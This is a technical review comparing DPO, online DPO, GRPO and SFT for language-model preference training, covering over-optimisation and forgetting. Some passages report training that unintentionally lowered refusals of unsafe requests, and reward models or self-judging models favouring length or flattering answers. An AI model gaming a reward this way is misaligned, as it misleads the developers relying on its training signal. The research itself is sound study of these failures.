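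The most worrying experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" resembles a sequential preference update. The experiment started with chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, a judge model labelled them, and refusals counted as better. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, and probability shifted from refusals to harmful answers.

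Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Training on a varied set of responses from other models also avoided the damage, so a model's own responses are not always the safer choice. An aligned model often gives two similar answers, which make poor pairs.

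IPO produced similar results in the single-word experiments, so a finite target for the margin does not solve the problem. But a fall in the chosen response's probability is not always harmful. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(reference model ‖ policy), which starts at zero and can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, answers improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, then got worse.

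### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found that it over-optimises much as RLHF does. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, their win rate rose and then fell. With low values of beta, which let the policy move further from the reference model, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

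A formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also describes these results well:

quality = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4, and falls to 0.98 by the time the divergence reaches 25. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the formula describes the rise and fall without explaining it.

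Larger models and IPO over-optimised less, and IPO also stayed closer to the reference model at the same beta. This is the best evidence so far that IPO's finite target helps with real language models, though Tang and colleagues found over-optimisation with IPO too.

Developers can't detect over-optimisation from the usual training statistics. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which models of a given size would write better summaries. Penalising length did not prevent over-optimisation either. The remedy is to save checkpoints early in the run and compare their answers.

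Rafailov and colleagues blame the coverage problem described earlier. With limited data, infinitely many policies can reach the lowest loss, including some that favour responses nobody compared. In a toy model trained on a single pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Xu and colleagues similarly try to prove that DPO has all of PPO's bad solutions and more. Their proof uses an artificial example in which the reference model gives a response zero probability, which a real language model never does. A small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses is more convincing. In it, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors on unseen responses, but the KL penalty largely kept them from affecting the PPO policy.

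### DPO against PPO in 2024

Two comparisons from 2024 shaped the debate, though both used models that are now old. In one, Xu and colleagues found that PPO did much better than DPO. On a safety dataset, Llama 2 7B gave safe answers 99.5% of the time after PPO and 55.4% after DPO. Most of this gap came from the data. The starting model had been trained on general instructions and rarely wrote answers like those in the preference pairs. Fine-tuning it on the safe responses first raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised the figure as high as 95.8%, but made the model less helpful. Razin and colleagues later found that such pairs were the most harmful.

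On dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and produced many meaningless fragments.

Ivison and colleagues compared the methods more evenly, starting every run from the same 13-billion-parameter model and using the same labelled pairs for both methods. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped by ability. The starting model scored 56.8.

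| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO with every dataset used to compare them, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

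PPO's gains over DPO were also uneven. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, but almost all of that difference came from the Chatbot Arena data, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on those data made the model less safe with both methods, but the drop was much larger with DPO. On the other four datasets, the average difference in safety between the methods was close to zero.

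A developer choosing between the two methods in 2024 could therefore expect a small gain from a well-tuned PPO, but the run would be slower and more complicated. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, though the GSM8K score rose by 5.

### Why new samples help when the data are the same

PPO and DPO differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what causes the gap. Tang and colleagues therefore compared an offline and an online method that both used the IPO loss. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online version trained a preference model on the same pairs, then repeatedly sampled two responses from the current policy and used the preference model to choose between them. The policy and preference model each had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human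 judgement.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online version generally produced better answers on all four tasks, and its peak performance was also higher. Tang and colleagues had tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, which if anything gave the offline version an advantage.

This result is puzzling because the preference model contains no information that was not already in the pairs. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations:

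- **The online data cover more responses.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline model on the result. In the original order, these pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. Shuffled, they did little better than the original dataset on three of the four tasks, though they nearly closed the gap on Chatbot Arena.
- **The online data are better written.** They trained an offline model on pairs from the final online policy, which wrote very good answers. The model improved only slightly on the SFT model.
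- **The preference model is a better judge.** It was indeed more accurate than the offline policies. But offline policies that judged the pairs more accurately did not write better answers. Online policies were right less than half the time on the fixed pairs and still wrote the best answers.

Offline data close to what the starting policy would write did help. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, so they do not have to come from exactly the current policy. The most likely explanation is that the policy learns most from comparisons between responses it is likely to write.

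Zhang and colleagues give more of the credit to the separate preference model. They cite *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) and the work of Tang and colleagues as evidence of the same gap. In their experiment with Pythia 2.8B, DPO won an average of 63.3% of comparisons with the SFT model and the dataset's chosen responses. Iterative DPO won 72.7%, and DP3O, which uses the preference model's probabilities but no new responses, won 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues call iterative DPO and DP3O comparable, but DP3O closed only about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The rest of the improvement presumably came from the new responses.

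They also show that an implicit reward easily fits noise. When they flipped preference labels at random, DPO's implicit reward could memorise all of them, while a separate preference model built on the same network did no better than guessing. This may partly explain why DPO over-optimises so early.

### Training a direct loss on the model's own samples

If fresh samples matter, a developer can collect them and still use the DPO loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use this loop:

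1. Copy the current policy's weights to the machines that generate text.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt.
3. Score the responses.
4. Pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.
5. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, and return to step 1 after s updates.

When s is 1, every pair comes from the current policy, and the method is online DPO. If the copying happens only once, before training, the method is offline DPO, though with the model's own responses. Values in between give semi-online DPO. Iterative DPO runs the same loop more slowly, working through a large batch of prompts, often the whole dataset, before it generates new responses.

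People can score the responses, as in Anthropic's weekly cycle, but they are too slow for a loop that needs new labels every few seconds. Most developers use a reward model, or a rule when the answers can be checked. Some have the model judge its own responses as it trains.

Both responses in a pair need to come from the policy. Pan and colleagues analyse a version in which the chosen responses are fixed and only the rejected ones are sampled from the policy, and find that it amounts to SFT on the chosen responses. This is easiest to see at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. The gradient of a policy's log-probability, averaged over its own samples, is zero, so the rejected responses contribute nothing on average and the update only raises the probability of the chosen ones.

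The loop makes DPO much less simple. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DPO took 0.92 hours and three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate responses. Online DPO still needs somewhat less computation than GRPO, because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of a whole group. Semi-online DPO saves more time, because the GPUs that generate responses can process all the prompts for the next s updates in parallel.

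It also becomes hard to say whether the method is "RL-free". Take two responses that the policy has just written, with rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues use it, subtracts the average reward of 0.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, its update then follows

0.5 × [∇ log π(better) − ∇ log π(worse)]

while the DPO update follows

beta × sigmoid(−margin) × [∇ log π(better) − ∇ log π(worse)]

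The GRPO and DPO updates push in exactly the same direction, but the size of GRPO's update depends on the rewards, while the size of DPO's depends on how far the policy has already separated the two responses. Online DPO is RL-free if the term means using an ordinary loss on pairs, but not if it means having no reward model and no sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues treat online DPO as RL, and Ivison and colleagues describe even ordinary DPO as an offline RL approach.

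### Offline, semi-online and online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems and general requests. A program checked the final answers to the mathematics problems. The general requests were prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a public reward model scored the responses. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and scores on two benchmarks of general requests.

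| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly the weakest method on every benchmark. It used the same reward model or checking program as the other methods, and responses from the same starting model, so its disadvantage must come from not refreshing the samples. This supports Tang and colleagues' emphasis on sampling.

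Neither online DPO nor GRPO was better overall. On Math500, the semi-online and online methods scored too similarly to rank, and on general requests, online DPO and GRPO each scored higher on one benchmark. Generating new responses after every 10 updates worked nearly as well as doing so after every update, except on Arena-Hard. Most of the benefit of RL seems to come from training on responses from a fairly recent version of the model, and little from the choice of loss. The evidence comes from one starting model with 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

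The result also conflicts with an earlier one. Xu and colleagues tried iterative DPO on programming problems, using test cases as nearly perfect labels, and it made Code Llama 34B worse than the SFT model (34.2% compared with 38.6% on introductory problems). When the model produced no correct answer, Xu and colleagues used one from the dataset as the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts and refreshed the samples far more often. Either difference, or the change of task, could explain why they succeeded.

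Lanchantin and colleagues report that online DPO runs often diverged suddenly. They reduced the problem by increasing epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus epsilon. If gradients are steady at 0.000001 and epsilon is 0.00000001, the update is 99% of full size. With epsilon at 0.0001, it is 1%. DPO's gradients shrink as margins grow. With a small epsilon, Adam scales them back up, so the policy keeps receiving nearly full-size updates based on what may be mostly noise.

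Three other problems appeared during training:

- **Shrinking answers.** On mathematics, keeping the original reference model made the answers more likely to collapse to very short ones, and performance fell with them. Updating the reference model along with the sampling policy reduced the risk.
- **Growing answers.** On general requests, answers became longer over time because the reward model favoured length. Lanchantin and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the checkpoint with the best reward after correcting for length.
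- **Less variety.** On mathematics, the model's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer options, with GRPO as well as with semi-online and online DPO. Adding a term to the loss to prevent this did not reliably work.

The loss of variety could be a particular problem for later updates. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, there is little to compare between its samples, and training on near-identical pairs can backfire, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows.

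Chosen responses often lose probability under DPO. In the mathematics runs, however, they lost little, and adding an SFT loss to protect them brought no benefit. A likely reason is that each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so the two differed in substance.

### Repeated rounds with unreliable labels

Repeatedly training on labels generated by a model can also reinforce the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by flipping a share of the original preference labels before any training. The table again shows the average win rate.

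| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still improved in each round and ended up better than DPO. With 45% flipped, it got worse in each round, and the final model won only 17% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from. DPO on the same labels did little harm, winning 52%. The preference model had learned almost nothing useful, but iterative DPO treated its ratings as certain. It kept choosing the responses rated highest and lowest, where the preference model's errors are likely to be largest.

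Real labels are rarely this bad, since even InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. But a preference model can be nearly this unreliable on a narrow topic for which it has few examples, and sequential updates often concern such topics. A developer should check the preference model on new human comparisons from the topic before starting a loop and again between rounds, because its accuracy falls as the policy changes.

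Letting a model judge its own responses should carry a similar risk. If the model favours long or flattering answers when judging, each round will select more of them, and the model that judges the next round will have been trained on that selection. Zhang and colleagues mention this approach but do not test it.

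## Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training on fresh samples helps a model learn new preferences. It may also help the model keep what it knew before, since several experiments have found that RL does less damage to earlier abilities than SFT. These results suggest an argument against direct methods:

1. How much a model forgets depends on how far its answers on the new task diverge from those of the starting model.
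2. On-policy training finds solutions that diverge little.
3. Direct methods train on offline data.

If all this is right, direct methods should forget more than RL. But the argument also assumes that offline training diverges further, and whether it does depends on the data.

### Divergence on the new task

The first two premises come from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings each for SFT and GRPO. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. The RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved on the new task. SFT models with similar gains lost much more, especially after training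 on mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

Finding out what forgetting depends on took more runs than were practical with language models, so the experiments used a small network. It first learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. It was then trained further on the digits alone, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different distributions over labels were perfectly accurate. RL could settle on any of these, while SFT had to copy an arbitrary one, such as labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

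The best predictor of forgetting was KL(starting model ‖ trained model), measured on the new task. The penalty in RLHF uses the opposite direction. This divergence averages over the starting model's responses, so it is large when the trained model no longer gives answers the starting model gave. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across SFT and RL. The RLHF direction explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the best predictor explained 71%.

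Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the small network's original answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. So offline training doesn't have to cause much forgetting if its data are close to what the starting model would produce.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across two small language models and three tasks, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. For each model and task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, as the first premise predicts. But the two versions of SFT did not always fit this pattern. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on general knowledge questions, SFT on its own correct answers gave a divergence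 of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks. SFT on a larger model's answers gave a larger divergence, 48.4, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points.

Divergences are also hard to compare between tasks. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 70.6 in the same Llama model without any loss elsewhere, while SFT on instruction following produced a divergence of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points. Divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign when a developer compares several runs on the same data, but a given value does not correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting.

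### Why on-policy training might stay close

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.3, B with 0.1 and C with 0.6, and that A and B are both correct. A policy that is always correct can divide its probability between A and B in any way. The one closest to the starting model keeps their original ratio, with 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Its divergence, KL(policy ‖ starting model), is 0.92. SFT on a dataset in which every answer is B would train the model to write only B, with a divergence of 2.30.

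Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL reaches the closest perfect policy under certain conditions. The reward must be either 0 or 1, and there must be a finite number of responses. The policies that the network can express must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class to which neural networks do not generally belong, as the paper acknowledges. One of these policies must also be perfect. (The proof further assumes that every policy gives every response some probability, which rules out a perfect policy unless all responses are correct. The result can therefore hold only as a limit.)

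The proof's most important condition is that each RL step refits the policy as closely as possible to its own correct responses, with any errors adding up to a finite total. Real RL takes small steps instead. If each answer in the example has its own adjustable score, ordinary RL at first raises A's score three times as fast as B's, because the model samples A three times as often. By the time 99% of answers are correct, A has a probability of about 95% and B about 4%. The divergence from the starting model is then 1.02, which is much lower than after SFT on B but higher than the 0.86 of the closest policy with the same accuracy.

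In the ideal case, DPO shares the property that this theorem proves for RL. Its best policy maximises reward minus beta times the divergence from the reference model, so no other policy with the same average reward is closer to that model. If A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0 and beta is 0.1, DPO's best policy also gives A about 75% and B about 25%.

This depends on the pairs covering all three answers. If every pair compares B with C, training can push the policy towards writing only B. The danger for DPO is therefore data that leave out good answers the model would have given anyway.

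### The test with SimPO

Two differences from SFT could explain why RL forgets less. RL trains on the model's own samples, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. One method, a simple version of the early RL algorithm REINFORCE, samples answers from the current policy and trains only on the correct ones.

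| Method | Samples from the current policy | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

Wrong answers made little difference, so the sampling seems to be what matters. The closest method to DPO in the study is SimPO, which lacks the reference model that is DPO's main protection against drift. The rejected answers came from another model, and the chosen ones were the same GPT-4o answers that SFT used, so the model being trained may have been unlikely to write either.

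The learning rates could also have contributed. SimPO relies on a small learning rate to limit drift, but its rates in this test started at 0.00001, ten times DPO's original default. GRPO's rates started at the same value, however. The test shows that learning from wrong answers is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting, but it does not show how much DPO would forget with pairs written by the model being trained.

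### How fresh the samples need to be

Chen and colleagues studied four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the others, as well as on mathematics and two safety datasets. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points. A negative loss means performance on the other tasks improved.

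| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| | REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| | REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO forgot far less than SFT on all three tasks and learned more on two of them. Removing its KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason GRPO forgot less.

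The researchers also varied how often SFT received new data. When the starting model wrote all the answers before training, SFT still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached at least comparable accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Training on answers saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

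These results matter for DPO because its standard recipe uses response pairs that the reference model generates before training. These pairs are only loosely on-policy, and SFT on data generated this way did badly. Semi-online DPO, which samples new responses every few updates, is closer to the form of SFT that did well. Chen and colleagues did not test either form of DPO, so this comparison is only suggestive.

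They explain the results by the direction of the divergence each method minimises. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ policy), which is large if the policy misses any response in the target distribution. RL minimises KL(policy ‖ target), which is large if the policy writes responses that the target makes unlikely. This second divergence doesn't force the policy to keep every kind of response, so one might expect RL to forget more.

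To see when this happens, they simulated the target as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the policy could form only one curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. The share of the old curve that the policy covered fell by 0.70 with RL and 0.64 with SFT. When the policy had two curves, RL moved one towards the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT took probability away from the old curve, reducing the overlap by 0.12. But RL also began to forget when the new target was far from where the policy started. A preference update towards behaviour the model almost never shows might therefore be risky with RL too.

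Of their tests, AlpacaEval, in which another model compares chat answers, comes closest to measuring human preferences. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4. After GRPO on each of the three tasks, it won between 41.2% and 43.1%. After SFT, it won 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%. The 0% came after training on arithmetic puzzles, possibly because the model had learned to answer everything as if it were a puzzle. GRPO preserved the earlier chat behaviour, but the new tasks all had answers that a program could check.

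### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven datasets of questions about images, one after another. With SFT, the model's final scores averaged 10.4 points below the best it had reached on each dataset. With GRPO, the gap was 2.3 points. GRPO also kept the model's score on MMLU-Pro at about 48%, while SFT lowered it from 47.5% to 30.6%.

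Lai and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because it updates the model selectively. GRPO makes no update when all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, whereas SFT trains the model towards the given answer even if the model already knows it or is far from being able to produce it. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated rather than proven.

Some evidence fits this explanation poorly. REINFORCE does not compare responses with a group average, yet models trained with it also forgot little in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues. Lai and colleagues removed the prompts that the model could not answer, which made up almost half the data. If updates from those prompts cause interference, removing them should reduce forgetting, but the gap between best and final scores grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

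The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. If the model always answers a prompt correctly, REINFORCE still makes each sampled answer more likely, but these updates cancel out on average because the answers come from the model's own distribution. On-policy sampling therefore produces much of the selectivity that Lai and colleagues observed in GRPO.

DPO has less of this protection early in training because every pair starts with the same gradient weight, even if the model already strongly favours the chosen response.

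The comparison between SFT and GRPO was also somewhat uneven. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and learned some tasks much better. On questions about medical images, for example, SFT finished with 62.2% and GRPO with 41.3%. A model that learns less from new data may forget less as a result. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models that perform similarly on the new task.

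Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed its average accuracy on the seven datasets, which fell from 60.0% to 59.5%. But training became unstable on the later datasets, and the team had to restart it several times from an earlier checkpoint. The penalty therefore did more to stabilise training than to help the model retain earlier tasks. It may also have helped preserve some general abilities, since removing it lowered the model's score on a test of recognising objects in images from 88.5% to 74.2% when the prompt asked the model to reason first.

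### Severe forgetting on newer tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues dispute that RL naturally resists forgetting. They point out that the datasets used by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have seen similar material during pretraining, which would make those tasks easier to retain. Luo and colleagues instead used five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts.

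The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL 4B, a model that accepts images and text. The methods include GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts its updates for whole responses instead of individual tokens. Backward transfer is calculated here from the other two columns.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
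| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

All the ordinary RL methods forgot substantially, though SFT forgot even more. The results are consistent with the claim that RL forgets less than SFT, but they contradict the claim that RL prevents forgetting. GSPO learned more than GRPO but also forgot more, so RL methods can differ considerably.

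Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence that matters is the one on old tasks. They prove that when a policy changes, its expected reward on an old task can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies. D is measured on prompts from the old task and text written by the old policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and responses have up to 200 tokens. If D is 0.0001, performance can fall by at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If D is 0.01, the limit is 1, which is no protection at all.

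The bound guarantees retention when divergence on the old task is small, although a large divergence need not cause forgetting. A small divergence on the new task does not guarantee retention, because a model can change little on the new prompts and a lot on others. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a language model has too many earlier abilities to test in full. Their measure should work best when old and new prompts are similar. Prompts are often similar in preference training, where a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset may both consist of ordinary chat requests, but none of these studies tests the measure in that setting.

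For the same reason, GRPO's usual KL penalty may not protect old tasks. Luo and colleagues report that the penalty consistently reduced learning across three model sizes but did not consistently improve final accuracy. It did, however, raise final accuracy by almost 4 points on the 4-billion-parameter model.

Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization, needs no old data:

1. After each task, it ranks the weights in each matrix by how far they moved during training.
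2. It adds those that moved most to a protected set.
3. During the next task, it adds a penalty to the RL loss, proportional to the average absolute change in the protected weights since the previous task ended.

Weights that moved a lot while the model learned a task are probably important to its behaviour on that task. A mathematical argument links how far a weight moves to its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weight affects the model's probabilities. The link holds only if the other influences on movement are roughly equal across weights, or at least large enough for many of the important ones.

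The method clearly improved retention. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, about the same as GSPO, so choosing weights by their movement mattered. The form of the penalty mattered just as much. The squared penalty derived from the theory gave 57.4%, while an absolute penalty gave 67.3%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a squared penalty allows small changes in many weights, which add up.

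The method also helped with general abilities. Qwen3-VL 4B averaged 59.5 across 11 other measures before training, 50.9 after GSPO and 64.3 after Continual Policy Optimization. The penalty uses only the weights, so a developer could add the same penalty to a DPO loss, though the study tested it only with RL. The developer would probably have to remove the penalty when an update is meant to reverse an earlier preference, because it would resist changes to the weights involved.

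### On-policy training that still drifts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, show that training a model on its own samples is not enough to prevent forgetting. They studied self-distillation, which uses two copies of a model. The first copy writes an answer. The second, which also sees extra information such as a correct solution, gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The samples are on-policy, but the target is not based on their rewards.

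In one experiment, a model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, self-distillation raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. After the fourth stage, the self-distilled model's mathematics accuracy was back down to 34.4%, and its tool-use accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. A version of self-distillation in which the second copy of the model gradually followed the first did even worse, with performance falling to near zero after the third stage.

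In the earlier example, a second copy that has seen solution B will favour B, although A is also correct. A policy that copies it completely ends up 1.39 nats further from the starting model than necessary. Wang and colleagues prove that this extra divergence equals the total difference between the second copy's next-token probabilities and those of the closest policy with the same success rate, averaged over the policy's responses.

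The second premise is therefore too broad. On-policy training tends to keep the model close to its starting point when it reweights the model's samples by reward, but the model can still drift if the loss pulls those samples towards something else. Several of the same researchers worked on the paper by Lai and colleagues, so the two papers are not entirely independent evidence for GRPO.

The third premise is also too broad, because online DPO samples from the current policy. When it samples one correct and one wrong response, its update points in the same direction as GRPO's. Online DPO is therefore more like GRPO than like self-distillation, and it may retain earlier abilities about as well as GRPO does. But none of the studies in this section measured forgetting with online DPO.

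### Direct evidence on DPO

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found in *CapTrack* that ordinary DPO does fairly well at limiting forgetting, which suggests that offline data do not cause heavy forgetting on their own. They further trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They compared DPO with instruction fine-tuning, which is SFT on prompts and answers, and measured changes from the original model on 28 benchmarks.

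Instruction fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in both domains. In a check with more closely matched training conditions, it lowered performance by 12.7% on average, while DPO lowered it by 2.4% to 2.7%. Running DPO after instruction fine-tuning recovered some of the loss. For example, after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, the Llama models' answers on general benchmarks covered 14.1% less of the relevant information than the original models' answers, but after DPO they covered 4.8% more.

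Training on legal data with DPO still lowered performance in other languages by about 9% in some models. It also reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in the Llama models, though the legal preferences were not meant to affect refusals. An average over many abilities can therefore hide the loss of a preference that a developer cares about.

DPO may also have forgotten less because it changed the models less. Thede and colleagues limited the effect of instruction fine-tuning, either by using LoRA or by averaging the trained weights with the original ones. Both approaches reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the gains on legal questions. A fair comparison with DPO would need to match what each method had learned.

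On the medium-sized models trained with legal data, GRPO caused about as much forgetting on average as DPO, but some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions and formats, use tools or keep track of a conversation. The comparison is small, covers one round of training and measures general abilities. Within those limits, it gives no reason to think that RL causes less forgetting than DPO.

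*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted open Qwen models for work in law, tax and journalism. The company used DPO before RL mainly to save computation, so this is not evidence that it chose DPO to prevent forgetting. The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5% across the company's benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model it started from. But its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, and its score on a safety measure called robustness fell from 66.7% to 60.3%. The training had many stages, so these figures do not show what DPO contributed. CapTrack also came from Thomson Reuters and shares three authors with *Thomson*, so the two papers are not independent.

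### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that trained the same model with DPO and with RL on the same sequence of preference updates under matched conditions. Bhandari and colleagues trained on preferences in sequence but used only DPO. The studies that found less forgetting with RL mostly compared it with SFT, on tasks with checkable answers.

Two comparisons come close to testing this, but their results conflict. In the LifeAlign experiments, CPPO, a version of PPO designed for learning preferences sequentially, forgot less than sequential training with no protection against forgetting. On the three tasks in the COPR experiments, CPPO forgot slightly more than DPO with replay. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RL, because CPPO has its own penalty for forgetting and the direct methods had different protections or none.

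A matched study would start from one aligned model and give every method the same preference pairs in the same order. It would need to include online DPO as well as offline DPO and RL, to separate the effect of the loss from that of the samples. It would also need to compare models that had learned the new preferences equally well, and test the earlier preferences on answers the models wrote themselves.

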